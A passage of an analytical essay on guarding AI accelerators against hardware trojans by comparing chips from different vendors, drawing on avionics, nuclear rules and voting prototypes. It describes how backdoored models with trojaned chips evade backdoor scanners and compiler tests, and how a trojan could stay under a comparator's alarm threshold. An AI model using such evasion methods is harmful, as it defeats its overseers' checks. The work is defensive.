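# Design diversity across AI chip vendors as a defense against common-mode hardware trojans

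## What is a common-mode hardware trojan, and how could a second vendor's chip expose it?

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during its design, manufacture or packaging. The altered chip works normally and passes its tests until a particular condition causes it to return a wrong result, leak data or stop working. This risk extends to accelerators, the chips that do neural-network arithmetic quickly, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

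A long-standing way to protect against computing errors is to run the same computation several times and compare the results. Each execution is called a copy, and the comparator checks whether the copies agree. This works well against accidents. A stray particle that flips a bit in one chip is very unlikely to flip the same bit in another at the same moment, so the results differ and the comparator raises an alarm.

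A trojan can defeat this protection. All chips of one model come from the same design files, so a trojan in the design is in every one of them. Given the same input, the redundant copies make the same mistake, and the comparator accepts the wrong answer because they agree. Engineers call this a common-mode (or common-cause) failure, in which one cause makes several redundant copies go wrong together. The proposed remedy is design diversity, which means building the copies differently so that one flaw is unlikely to be in all of them. For AI, that could mean running the same AI model on accelerators from two vendors.

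### Where a trojan can enter

Many companies contribute to one accelerator. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life. It concludes that a trojan can enter the silicon only during design, integration or manufacturing, before the chip is packaged.

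A chip company rarely designs every circuit itself. It licenses ready-made design blocks from other firms and combines them with its own work, so a dishonest employee at a supplier could hide a trojan in a block before the chip company receives it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, an expert named Hicks compares the design stage to writing software and considers it a much easier place to insert a trojan than the factory.

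An attacker could also insert a trojan through the software used to design chips. Engineers describe what a chip should do in a specialised language, and software tools translate that description into logic gates and then into a physical layout. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, examined what an attacker could do by compromising these tools or their third-party components. They listed 717 possible attacks, rated 60 as highly feasible and carried out three. They reached 717 by combining entry points, techniques and design stages, so the figure counts theoretical routes. The three attacks were carried out on open-source tools, while makers of leading accelerators rely mostly on commercial ones. The difference in vulnerability between the two may be smaller than this suggests, because Cadence, a large commercial supplier, acknowledges in its annual report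 that open-source code in its products may introduce vulnerabilities.

The accelerator company's own designers could also insert a trojan, as could an outside design house. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, describes how such a house may turn the logic into a layout file, which a foundry (a factory that makes chips, often to other companies' designs) uses to prepare the masks that pattern the silicon. The design is then outside the control of the company that ordered it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) lists three possible culprits at this stage: a dishonest or compromised foundry, a single rogue process engineer, and someone who intercepts the design files in transit. Nobody can patch a trojan added then, because it is in the physical circuit. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on a fairly modern 7-nanometre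 design, in which attackers tried to add trojans to layouts that defenders had hardened.

After fabrication, a packaging company encloses the silicon. Many large processors now combine several smaller dies, called chiplets, in one package, and Semiconductor Engineering warns that a commercial chiplet market will make their origins harder to trace. A malicious chiplet could therefore arrive at the packaging stage even if nobody tampers with the other dies. The testing company cannot add a trojan to finished silicon, but Rekhi and colleagues still treat testing as critical because a compromised tester could let altered chips through.

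Finally, a manufacturer mounts the packaged chip on a board and loads its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Tampering at this stage mostly involves the firmware rather than the chip's circuits. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), changes to hardware most plausibly happen during design or manufacturing, and changes to firmware during programming, repair or refurbishment.

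Rekhi and colleagues also rank insider threats, giving a conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer a level of 10. The level falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They reason that designers know the circuit well enough to choose a very rare condition for activating the trojan, while a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where an inspector has a better chance of finding it. The levels only rank the threats, and they reflect the analysts' judgment rather than measured attacks.

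A trojan inserted by an accelerator company's own designers affects only that company's chips, so a second vendor is a good defense against it. A trojan from a licensed block, a design tool or a foundry could reach several vendors' chips at once, and competing accelerators do share some of these suppliers.

### Trigger and payload

A trojan usually has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it then does. An attacker wants a trigger that testers will almost never produce by accident. It may be a pattern in the data, a sequence of events or the passage of time. Two recent demonstrations show how this can work in AI hardware.

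*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) split an attack between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. Small changes to the model caused one to three of its artificial neurons to produce an unusually strong signal when a 3-by-3-pixel square was placed on any picture. The model still gave the right label. The trojan consisted of two small circuits, one that detected the signal and another that raised the score of a label the attacker had chosen.

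The team tested the attack on four standard image collections. The altered models assigned the attacker's label to between 93% and 100% of the pictures that carried the trigger when the trojan was present, and to at most 0.6% when it was absent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 3 percentage points. Two tools that inspect models for hidden backdoors found nothing in any trial, which is unsurprising because the model misbehaves only when the trojan is present. Someone who checked the model on a clean computer before deployment would also have found it harmless.

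The circuits were also very small. Amgain and colleagues report that they added as little as 0.01% to area and power, and at most 0.10% to area and 3.39% to power, across the designs examined. The trojan has a fixed size, so its share shrinks as the accelerator grows. They argue that normal variation between manufactured chips hides such differences. However, these figures come from design software set to an old 45-nanometre process, and the team did not manufacture a chip. It also excluded GPUs and concentrated on small custom accelerators for devices such as sensors and vehicles.

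In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) ran their trojan on a physical FPGA board. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. They used FINN, a compiler that turns a trained neural network into an FPGA accelerator. Their attack altered the compiler's output and left the trained model untouched. The trigger was a counter that activated the payload either on every fifth picture or on the fifth picture and all later ones, depending on the mode.

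Once activated, the most damaging version made every prediction the same class. Accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on small photographs, which is what guessing would achieve with ten classes. Speed stayed close to normal, and power use stayed within 9 milliwatts of the clean version. The compiler's check missed the trojan because it tests one input at a time and resets the circuit before each test, so the counter never reaches five. The added circuitry was easier to notice than HAMLOCK's, increasing one type of circuit element by up to 7.49%. A drop to 10% accuracy would also alarm any attentive user, but milder versions lowered accuracy by as little as 0.90 percentage points.

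### Has anyone found one in a commercial accelerator?

As of December 2026, no trojan appears to have been publicly confirmed in a commercial AI accelerator. Amgain and colleagues, who have reason to stress the danger, concede a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" for such chips. They point to documented backdoors in other hardware, including a military-grade FPGA that researchers examined in 2012.

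The best-known accusation, still unproven, concerns Nvidia's H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator had summoned the company over concerns that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. According to CPO Magazine, the regulator cited unnamed US security experts. Nvidia denied the charge, and heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* quotes a blog post in which the company rules out any back doors, kill switches or spyware.

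It is hard to know how reassuring the lack of known cases should be. A well-made trojan would be hard to find, and few buyers can inspect a modern accelerator. But most adversaries have easier attacks available, and few people have the access needed to insert a trojan. The motive is at least plausible. Smith and Ingram (2025) observe in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attackers on AI systems, who once sought mainly to break into networks, are increasingly interested in manipulating outputs, for instance by degrading accuracy or flooding operators with false alarms.

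Design diversity is therefore meant to defend against an attacker who has access to one vendor's supply chain before the chip is finished and can make a small, lasting change to every unit of a given chip. The attacker may also know which AI model the chip will run, or be able to supply the inputs that trigger the trojan. The defender cannot inspect the silicon, but can buy chips from another vendor and has a comparator that the attacker does not control.

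### What the second chip contributes

Suppose a company runs a traffic-sign classifier on two identical accelerators, both with a HAMLOCK-style trojan. When they receive a picture of a stop sign with the trigger pattern on it, both chips return "speed limit", so the comparator finds no difference and the wrong label goes through. The company then replaces one accelerator with a chip from another vendor that does not have the trojan. Given the same picture, the original chip still returns "speed limit", but the new one returns "stop", and the comparator detects the conflict.

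Amgain and colleagues did not test this defense, but they ran the same altered models with and without the trojan, which gives an idea of how often the defense would work. On traffic signs, the models produced the attacker's label for at least 96.8% of trigger pictures with the trojan and at most 0.2% without it. The difference was at least 96.8 percentage points for each model they tested, so a trojaned chip and a clean one would disagree on at least that share of trigger pictures, assuming the second vendor's chip behaves like their clean version.

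A conflict between two chips shows that something is wrong, but not which chip is at fault. The comparator receives one "stop" and one "speed limit" whichever chip is wrong, so the operator has to halt the system, fall back on a safe action or find the correct answer another way. With three copies, the comparator can act as a voter and accept the majority result, which masks the error and lets the system keep running. If at most *f* copies can be wrong, *f* + 1 copies are enough to detect an error and 2*f* + 1 are enough to outvote it.

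The choice of the third chip matters, as the table shows for a trojan in make A only.

| Copies | Results on a trigger input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | wrong, wrong | Agreement; the error passes |
| A, B | wrong, right | Conflict; the faulty chip is unknown |
| A, B, C | wrong, right, right | The vote gives the right answer |
| A, A, B | wrong, wrong, right | The vote gives the wrong answer |

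In the last row, the two trojaned chips outvote the clean one. A company that adds one chip from another vendor to a pair it already owns gets a useful alarm if it investigates every disagreement. If it follows the majority instead, it is no better protected than before. Masking a trojan by majority vote requires chips of three different makes, at most one of which has the trojan.

### When the comparison misses a trojan

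The comparison can detect a trojan only if the trojan activates during a computation that the defender compares. Running everything twice is expensive, so a defender may check only a random sample. If the defender checks a fraction *p* of all computations and the trojan activates *k* times, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, assuming that the trojan cannot distinguish checked computations from the rest. With a 1% sample, that chance is 63% for a trojan that activates 100 times, but 1% for one that activates only once, at a moment the attacker has chosen.

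The payload also has to change the output enough for the comparator to detect it. A trojan that leaks secrets or reports the chip's location, as the Chinese regulator alleged of the H20, can leave every answer correct. Small changes to the output can also go undetected, because chips from different vendors round numbers differently and the comparator has to tolerate some disagreement.

Comparing two vendors' chips can expose a trojan only if the same trojan is not in both. If the attacker compromised a supplier that both vendors use, the two chips may fail together, just as two identical chips would. Two different trojans are less of a concern, because they would have to activate on the same input and produce the same wrong answer to escape detection.

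Comparing identical chips can sometimes expose a trojan too. FINN-Tro's trigger is a counter inside each chip, so the trojans in two boards that had processed different numbers of pictures would activate at different times and the boards' outputs would disagree, at least in the version that acts on every fifth picture. HAMLOCK's trigger is in the input, so the trojans in all copies that receive that input activate together. A careful attacker who expected redundancy would therefore prefer a trigger in the input.

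### Faults, ageing and other causes of disagreement

A chip can give wrong answers without containing a trojan. Radiation, heat and manufacturing defects cause random faults, which normally affect one chip at a time, so a second chip of the same make can detect most of them. Attackers can also cause faults deliberately while a chip is running. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes work at the University of Toronto in which flipping one bit in a GPU's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. That attack exploits a weakness in an unaltered chip, so it requires no access to the supply chain.

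The same goes for a demonstration by the security company Eclypsium, which Lyngaas (2026) publicized in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the researchers remotely changed the stored weights of a model on an Nvidia platform, and the model then advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium thinks other vendors' hardware has the same problem. Nvidia replied that strong memory protection blocks this route. An attack like this leaves the arithmetic correct but changes the weights it uses, so a second machine helps only if its own copy of the weights is intact.

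Ageing is harder to separate from sabotage. Transistors naturally slow down with use, and eventually a circuit may miss its timing and produce errors. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) showed in simulation that a malicious foundry or block supplier could speed up this ageing by rearranging existing connections, with almost no added circuitry. The chip computed correctly when new, but after four years accuracy had fallen by up to 64%, and by an average of 51% for image-recognition networks and 14% for transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. This fits the usual definition of a trojan, with wear as the trigger. Because manufacturing variation makes individual chips age at different rates, two identical accelerators might well start to disagree before both failed, but a second vendor's chip would give a more dependable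 reference.

Repeating a computation on the suspect chip can help identify the cause of an error. A random fault will usually disappear, while a trojan triggered by the data should produce the same error again. A trojan triggered by a counter or clock may not repeat the error, and Amgain and colleagues warn that its effects would look like an ordinary hardware glitch.

Even a repeatable disagreement between two vendors' chips does not prove that either chip is bad. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a technique from the security company CertiK that hides a backdoor in a model and uses small differences in floating-point arithmetic to activate it on particular hardware. Two copies of such a model would disagree even if both chips were exactly as their makers designed them. An investigator would have to examine the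 model and the software as well as the chips before blaming a vendor.

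## What have aircraft and nuclear plants learned from using dissimilar computers?

Aircraft makers have used dissimilar computers in flight controls since the 1980s. They were guarding against mistakes rather than sabotage, but a design error, like a trojan inserted during design, is present in every processor of that type. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) calls such a flaw a generic fault.

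The best-documented examples come from fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers turn the pilot's movements into electrical commands for the elevators, rudder and other control surfaces. If the computers all shut down, or agree on a wrong command, the crew may lose control of the plane. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) reports that aviation rules limit the probability of a catastrophic combination of failures to about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate this probability for parts that break at random, but Airbus relies on qualitative arguments for design errors, according to *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001). Airbus and Boeing both added dissimilar computers to reduce the risk from design errors, but arranged them differently.

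### The Boeing 777

The 777 was Boeing's first airliner with fly-by-wire controls. It has three primary flight computers, or channels, each with three lanes. A lane is a computer with its own processor, and all nine lanes calculate the same commands.

*Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (Yeh, 2005), a patent application by a Boeing engineer, describes a system in which the three lanes of each channel use dissimilar processors and compilers (programs that translate source code into a processor's instructions). A flaw in one type of processor affects one lane in every channel and leaves each channel with two sound lanes.

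Other accounts differ from Yeh's. Siewiorek and Narasimhan, in *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications*, place the dissimilar processors in different channels. In *Boeing B-777*, Bartley (2001), who also worked at Boeing, calls the nine lanes "identical", though this may simply mean that the lanes do the same job. Yeh is probably right, as he wrote Boeing's own papers on the design and is specific on this point.

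Lala and Harper described the original plan in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* in January 1994, while GEC Avionics in Britain was still designing the computer. The plan called for twelve processors from three manufacturers, with a different programming language for each type. By 1994 the designers had cut this to nine processors and one language, Ada, and had chosen the Motorola 68040, Intel 80486 and AMD 29050.

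Siewiorek and Narasimhan report that Boeing then used three Ada compilers on a single body of source code. The company concentrated on getting the requirements right instead of paying separate teams to write the program several times. An error in the source code would therefore be in all nine lanes. An AI model running on two vendors' chips has the same weakness, because both chips load the same weights.

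In the system Bartley describes, one lane in each channel acts as master and transmits the results, while the other two run the same calculations and can declare the master failed. The channels then exchange their commands for each actuator, the device that moves a control surface, and each channel takes the middle value. If the three commands are 4.9, 5.0 and 12.0 degrees, every channel selects 5.0. If only one of the three values is bad, the middle one is either good or lies between two good ones, so the selection is safe even before anyone identifies the fault.

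The comparison between dissimilar lanes inside each channel is what protects the aircraft from a shared hardware flaw. Taking the middle value would not stop a trojan by itself, because if the master lanes in all three channels had the same trojaned processor, all three commands could be wrong, including the middle one.

Yeh calls this design expensive and proposes cutting each channel to two dissimilar lanes. When lanes disagree, a two-lane channel has to drop out (fail-passive), whereas a three-lane channel can continue (fail-operational).

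The cheaper design would also let an attacker disable the aircraft's main computers. A trojan in one type of processor could make the two lanes disagree in every channel at the same moment, and all the channels would drop out together. The attacker could not steer the aircraft this way. If the existing 777 loses its primary computers, it can fall back on a direct mode in which the electronics that drive the actuators, which are mainly analog, ignore the primary computers' commands.

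### Airbus

Each Airbus flight computer has two lanes. The command lane controls the actuators, while the monitor lane does its own calculation and compares the two results. If they differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. Briere and colleagues report that the A320 has five such computers and can fly safely on any one of them.

Traverse and colleagues explain that the two lanes in each computer have basically the same hardware design but run different software. The hardware differs between the two types of computer on the aircraft. On the A320, Thomson-CSF made the two computers for the elevators and ailerons, while SFENA and Aerospatiale made the three for the spoilers and elevators. On later aircraft, the two types are primary computers, which run the elaborate control functions, and simpler secondary computers.

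| Aircraft | Main type of computer | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| A320 | Motorola 68010 | Intel 80186 |
| A330 and A340 | Intel 80386 | Intel 80286 |
| A340-500 and A340-600 | Intel 486 DX4 | Sharc signal processor |
| A380 | PowerPC 755 | Sharc signal processor |

Airbus's own engineers confirm the processor families for the A320 and A380. The two middle rows come from *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016), slides by the same Boeing engineer. If he is right, the early A330 and A340 used two different processors, both from Intel. That gives some protection against an accidental design error, but much less against a dishonest Intel employee with access to both designs.

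Airbus uses the second type of computer mainly as a backup. For each function, one computer is active and the others stand by, so the dissimilar computer takes over if the active one shuts down but does not routinely check the active one's answers. The lanes that check each other have similar hardware, and a trojan in the type of processor they share could corrupt both. The lanes run different software, which makes an identical error less likely because data that triggers the trojan in one program may never appear in the other. Boeing's arrangement is still the better model for detecting a hardware trojan because it compares different processors directly.

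Airbus also found that dissimilarity can disappear unless someone manages it. The company once let its two design teams choose components independently and expected their choices to differ. As the number of suppliers shrank, the teams became more likely to pick some of the same parts. Traverse and colleagues therefore describe a move from "random" to managed dissimilarity, in which the teams agree to use different components. Similarly, a buyer of AI chips could order from two vendors and find that both depend on one supplier. To avoid this, the buyer needs a list of each vendor's parts, which an aircraft manufacturer can demand more easily than an accelerator customer can.

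Traverse and colleagues describe two flights in which the second type of computer helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both elevator and aileron computers stopped working. A batch of these computers contained a component that did not quite meet its specified temperature range. On an A340, an unusual failure of a single component trapped the logic of all three primary computers until a reset. In each case, the secondary computers, which were of a different type, kept working.

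These cases are the best direct evidence for dissimilar hardware in airliners, although they come from the manufacturer that chose the design. In these cases, computers stopped rather than agreeing on a wrong answer. Traverse and colleagues also say their precautions are valuable against malicious faults and attacks, but they don't test or analyze any.

### Butler's objection

Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, is more sceptical, suggesting that adding dissimilar hardware could be "straining at a gnat". Butler, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, knew of no safety-critical system lost to a hardware design error, whereas errors in application software had caused many losses. He attributes this to hardware's lower complexity and the industry's more rigorous checking.

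Butler also warns that dissimilarity can make a system less safe. Redundant computers need extra logic to compare results, remove faulty units and hand over control. This logic can become a new single point of failure, because a mistake in it can bring down the whole system. Most of the problems found in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter, were in this kind of logic. Butler would probably use dissimilar hardware only where the designers commit to proving the managing logic mathematically.

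An incident in 2020 supports his second point. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) describes how all three primary flight computers on an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei on June 14. The Aviation Safety Network reports that the spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers did not work. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway, and all 87 people on board were safe.

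Daniels had summarized the Taiwanese investigators' explanation a few months earlier, in *A real-world Byzantine failure* (2021). The command and monitor lanes were not synchronized closely enough, so they disagreed, and the comparison meant to contain a fault caused all three primary computers to disconnect themselves. The two lanes have similar hardware, so the incident provides little evidence about dissimilar processors, but it shows how dangerous false alarms can be. Lanes with different processors may drift further apart in timing, which would make the comparison harder to get right.

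A simpler option is to keep a separate backup that does only the essentials. The Space Shuttle had four primary computers and a fifth as a backup, which NASA added because a software error could affect all four primaries. Lala and Harper specify that the fifth computer had different software but identical hardware, although Butler calls it dissimilar. With identical hardware, a trojan in the processor would have been in all five computers.

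According to Butler, the backup was never used in flight. He also points out that it is hard to decide when such a machine should take over. If it can take control by itself, a faulty backup may replace a healthy primary system, but if it has to wait for the primary system to give up control, it may wait too long. The decision therefore has to involve a person. The Shuttle's designers gave the astronauts a manual switch, but the crew still had to recognize the problem in time.

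Designers who favor dissimilar hardware have several answers to Butler. Hitt and Mulcare point to a design error in the floating-point unit of a widely used, high-performance microprocessor, presumably Intel's Pentium, whose division errors became public in 1994. The error shows that a chip can pass a large company's tests, sell in large numbers and still return wrong results in every copy. Briere and colleagues accept the extra development cost because a failure common to all five A320 computers could cause the total loss of the electrical flight controls. They treat dissimilarity as an additional precaution and do not lower their software standards because of it.

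Neither side's evidence refutes the other's. The Pentium error did not destroy a safety-critical system, and the two Airbus cases involved a substandard part and a component failure rather than a logical error in a processor. Butler himself accepts that dissimilarity can help with defective parts. Many critical systems have also done without dissimilarity. Lala and Harper report identical hardware in the US Navy's Seawolf submarine and no design diversity in airliners' digital engine controls.

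The first half of Butler's argument is much weaker for trojans. Accidental hardware errors have rarely caused disasters, but we can't infer from that how often someone will insert a deliberate error or how much damage it will do. Unlike an engineer who makes a mistake, an attacker can choose to put the error where it will do the most harm. Modern accelerators are also far more complex than the processors in the flight computers of Butler's time. His warning about the managing logic applies more strongly to trojans, because an attacker may target the comparator.

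### Diversity rules for nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's protection system monitors quantities such as pressure and neutron flux, and shuts the reactor down when the readings leave a safe range. It normally has several redundant channels. If they all run the same software on the same hardware, a shared flaw could prevent them all from acting.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out its policy on common-mode failures in digital protection systems in 1993. Applicants had to analyze what would happen if such a failure occurred during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse way to perform that function or a different function that would also protect the reactor. The backup could be a simpler system of good quality. The control room also needed independent manual controls for the critical safety functions.

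Regulators then had to decide how different two systems should be. NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 guide that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote for the NRC, distinguishes six kinds of diversity:

- **Design:** the systems solve the problem in different ways.
- **Equipment:** they use different hardware.
- **Functional:** they perform different physical functions, such as inserting control rods or injecting boron.
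- **Human:** different people design, build or test them.
- **Signal:** they act on different measurements, such as pressure and temperature.
- **Software:** they run different programs.

A second vendor's accelerator provides equipment diversity and some human and design diversity. It does not provide signal or functional diversity, because both chips receive the same input and run the same model.

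The guide also ranks differences in equipment. Fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers come first, followed by fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer. The same design from two manufacturers ranks lower. This order suits accidental errors, which usually come from the design. It suits sabotage less well, because a dishonest manufacturer could put trojans in two different products, while making one clean design at two independent factories would at least protect against a rogue factory.

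In 2010 Oak Ridge National Laboratory extended these ideas for the NRC in NUREG/CR-7007, which sets out three strategies for combining kinds of diversity. The first uses different technologies, such as an analog system and a digital one. The second uses different approaches within a technology, such as a microprocessor and an FPGA. The third uses different architectures within a technology, such as two families of microprocessor. Graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD would probably belong to the third group, in which the hardware differs least.

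The NRC has since made its policy more flexible. In 2022 its staff proposed in SECY-22-0076 letting applicants use risk estimates to justify measures other than diversity, and the Commission approved an amended version in May 2023. Applicants can still install a diverse system, but they may instead argue that careful design or another safeguard is adequate for the risk. The NRC added the change in 2024 to Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19, the guidance its staff use to review digital safety systems.

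This brings the regulator somewhat closer to Butler's position that diversity is one tool among several. However, the method is hard to apply to trojans, because a risk estimate needs some idea of how often a failure will occur, and nobody has a meaningful frequency for the sabotage of a particular chip. The NRC guidance is about latent design defects, as its full title shows, and a separate regulation covers cyberattacks.

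### What carries over to AI chips

Flight computers have an advantage that AI systems lack: they compare physical quantities that cannot change very quickly. Suppose two healthy lanes read their sensors at slightly different times. Butler gives a limit on how far apart their outputs can be:

difference ≤ *T* × max |d*f*/d*t*|

Here *T* is the time between sensor readings and the second term is the fastest rate at which the output *f* can change. If a lane reads its sensors every 40 milliseconds and the commanded angle can change by at most 50 degrees per second, the outputs should differ by no more than 2 degrees. A larger difference indicates a fault. There is no comparable physical limit on how much two possible choices for a chatbot's next word can differ.

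Even with physical limits, engineers have struggled to set thresholds. Lala and Harper recount that the F-16's developers had considerable trouble avoiding false alarms without missing real faults. Lala and Harper prefer computers whose outputs match bit for bit, which requires the same starting state, the same inputs, the same sequence of operations and closely matched timing. Chips from different vendors often perform different sequences of arithmetic operations, so a buyer cannot assume that their results will match exactly.

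Aircraft can also wait before reacting to a disagreement. In Yeh's two-lane design, the comparator keeps an error score, adding a fixed amount whenever the lanes differ by more than the threshold and subtracting another amount when they agree. It reports a fault only when the score passes a limit, so a momentary disturbance doesn't disable a healthy computer.

A trojan could exploit this tolerance for brief errors. If it corrupts a fraction *q* of the cycles at regular intervals, the score will not build up as long as *q* is less than *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, the trojan could corrupt nearly half of all cycles without raising an alarm, as long as a single error does not reach the limit. A brief wrong command may hardly move a large control surface before a correct one follows, but in an AI system one wrong answer can do all the harm the attacker wants. A comparator that waits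 for repeated errors would therefore be a poor choice for AI.

Flight software is also much easier to repeat than AI workloads. Traverse and colleagues describe programs that run the same tasks in a fixed order at a fixed period, and the computers that run them account for a small part of an airliner's cost. Boeing could run every calculation in nine lanes, but an AI company that did the same would need nine times as many accelerators, which are already among its largest expenses.

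The greatest difference between these systems and a defense against hardware trojans is that trojans involve an adversary. Hitt and Mulcare's table of common-mode faults covers only unintentional ones. A designer guarding against accidents can reasonably concentrate on the most likely ones, but an attacker will look for whatever the designer left out, such as a component that two vendors share, the comparator's tolerance, or the software that both chips run.

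Avionics has a theory of Byzantine faults, in which a component misbehaves in arbitrary ways, such as by sending different values to different recipients. Lala and Harper design for faulty units that may even show "seemingly intelligent malicious behavior". Their system needs at least 3*f* + 1 units to ensure that all healthy units agree on an input when up to *f* units are faulty, or four units for a single fault. A majority vote needs only 2*f* + 1 units if the healthy units have all received the same input.

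This guarantee holds only if no more than *f* units are faulty, and a trojan in a processor design the units share breaks that condition. Against such an attack, each make of chip counts as one unit, however many machines use it. An AI operator could avoid needing a fourth make by having one trusted machine send the same input to every accelerator and collect the results. The whole defense would then depend on that machine, the kind of single point of failure Butler warned about.

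## What systems have been built to compute safely on untrusted chips from several suppliers?

Researchers have built several prototypes in which a small trusted component directs processors that may contain trojans. Unlike the designers of flight computers, they planned for deliberate sabotage from the start. None of the prototypes described here runs a neural network, but they give an idea of how much overhead a diverse system adds and what its owner still has to trust.

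### SAFER PATH

*SAFER PATH* (2012), by Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, presented a design for the Australian military, which buys commercial processors and cannot verify that they are free of trojans. The three assumed that any processor might contain an active trojan, and placed a block of trusted logic between the processors and the memory.

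The processors in each bank of three run the same program in lockstep from one shared memory. Each time they fetch an instruction or read or write data, the trusted logic compares their requests. If at least two match, it carries out the matching request. If all three differ, it cancels the request and resets the processors. A trojan in one processor therefore cannot write a false result to memory or read data that the program does not need.

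Each processor still sees the data it works on and could leak it another way, for instance through radio signals. SAFER PATH limits such leaks by moving the program between banks. The program saves its state to memory and signals the trusted logic, which disconnects the bank, picks another pseudo-randomly and resets the processors. The new bank loads the saved state and continues.

To test this, the team ran part of a standard encryption program, AES-128, and switched banks after every 32 bits of new key material, so that no processor had access to more than 32 bits of the key at a time. Switching made the program about 2.3 times slower. Voting alone did not reduce the speed, although it takes three processors to do the work of one.

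The prototype had 30 simple 32-bit Leon3 processors, arranged in ten banks on a single FPGA. The trusted part, the voting and switching logic, used 1,096 lookup tables, the small configurable circuits that implement logic on an FPGA. One Leon3 core needs 2,516, so the trusted part was less than half the size of one processor and about 1.5% of the size of all 30.

The team then forced processors to misbehave. When one processor in a bank made a wrong request, the program continued correctly. When two made the same wrong request, the system carried it out. A trojan in the Leon3 design would have had the same effect, because all 30 processors were identical. Beaumont and colleagues assumed that independent companies could design variants of one processor with different tools and make them in different factories, but did not obtain any such variants. The prototype shows that the voting and switching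 work, but it doesn't test the diversity the defense depends on. The design also does not protect the shared memory against trojans.

### Voting across different processors

The same team partly closed this gap a year later. In *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors*, Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby (2013) concede that matching variants of one processor are hard to buy. They instead combined three existing designs with different instruction sets: the Leon3, the mblite and the very small zpu.

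These processors run different machine code at different speeds, so the trusted logic cannot compare them at every step. Each one runs its own compiled version of the program from local memory. The logic compares only their requests to a common memory and to devices such as a keyboard or screen. It acts only after all three processors have made their next request, and the programmer has to ensure that the versions make the same requests in the same order.

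A program that found the prime numbers below 5,000 took 732 seconds on a zpu alone and 1,436 seconds on a group of three processors with voting. The group can run only as fast as its slowest processor, but most of the extra time was spent passing requests to the trusted logic. Switching between four such groups added no noticeable delay.

The prototype required all three processors to agree and halted whenever one misbehaved. This protects against wrong answers, but a single trojan can stop the machine. The processors also shared one FPGA, so a trojan in that chip could have corrupted all three. Beaumont and colleagues suggest using separate chips on a board, which is closer to what a buyer of accelerators would do.

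Car electronics face a similar timing problem. Safety-critical chips often contain two identical cores in lockstep, running the same instructions while a circuit compares their outputs. Georgia Tech's *Heterogeneous Lock-Step Processors* describes Hecocefta, a variant that uses different processor architectures to protect against cyberattacks as well as random failures. The paper's main contribution is a method for keeping two such processors synchronized.

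Accelerators would have to compare results as they leave the chip, such as at the end of a layer or of the whole computation, instead of voting on each memory request. The prime-number program made about 53 million voted requests, or roughly 37,000 a second, whereas a large accelerator moves terabytes of data a second to and from its memory. Two vendors' chips also divide up a matrix multiplication differently, so their memory requests would not match even if both chips were working correctly.

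Diverse chips are easier to obtain for AI than for the case the Australian team began with. A military buyer in 2012 would have had to commission variants of a processor, while rival accelerators that can run the same AI models are already on sale.

### Myst

Repeating a computation on several chips exposes its data to all of them. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a system that avoids this for cryptographic keys. Myst has 120 smart-card chips on one board, in 40 groups of three. The three chips in each group come from different manufacturers, and the key stays secret as long as at least one of them is uncompromised.

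No chip ever holds the whole private key. Each chip *i* in a group of three picks a random number *x*ᵢ as its share, and the private key is the sum *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃. Each chip then multiplies its share by *G*, a public point on an elliptic curve (a set of points with its own rule for addition), and publishes the result. Adding the three results gives the public key, *x*·*G*. Computing a share from its published result is infeasible.

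A dishonest chip could wait for the other two results and choose its own so that the total matched a key it already had. To prevent this, Myst makes every chip first send a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of its result. The chips reveal their results only after exchanging hashes, and stop if any result does not match its hash.

An encrypted message consists of two points, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and the original message is *C*₂ − *x*·*C*₁. The chips can calculate the second term in pieces:

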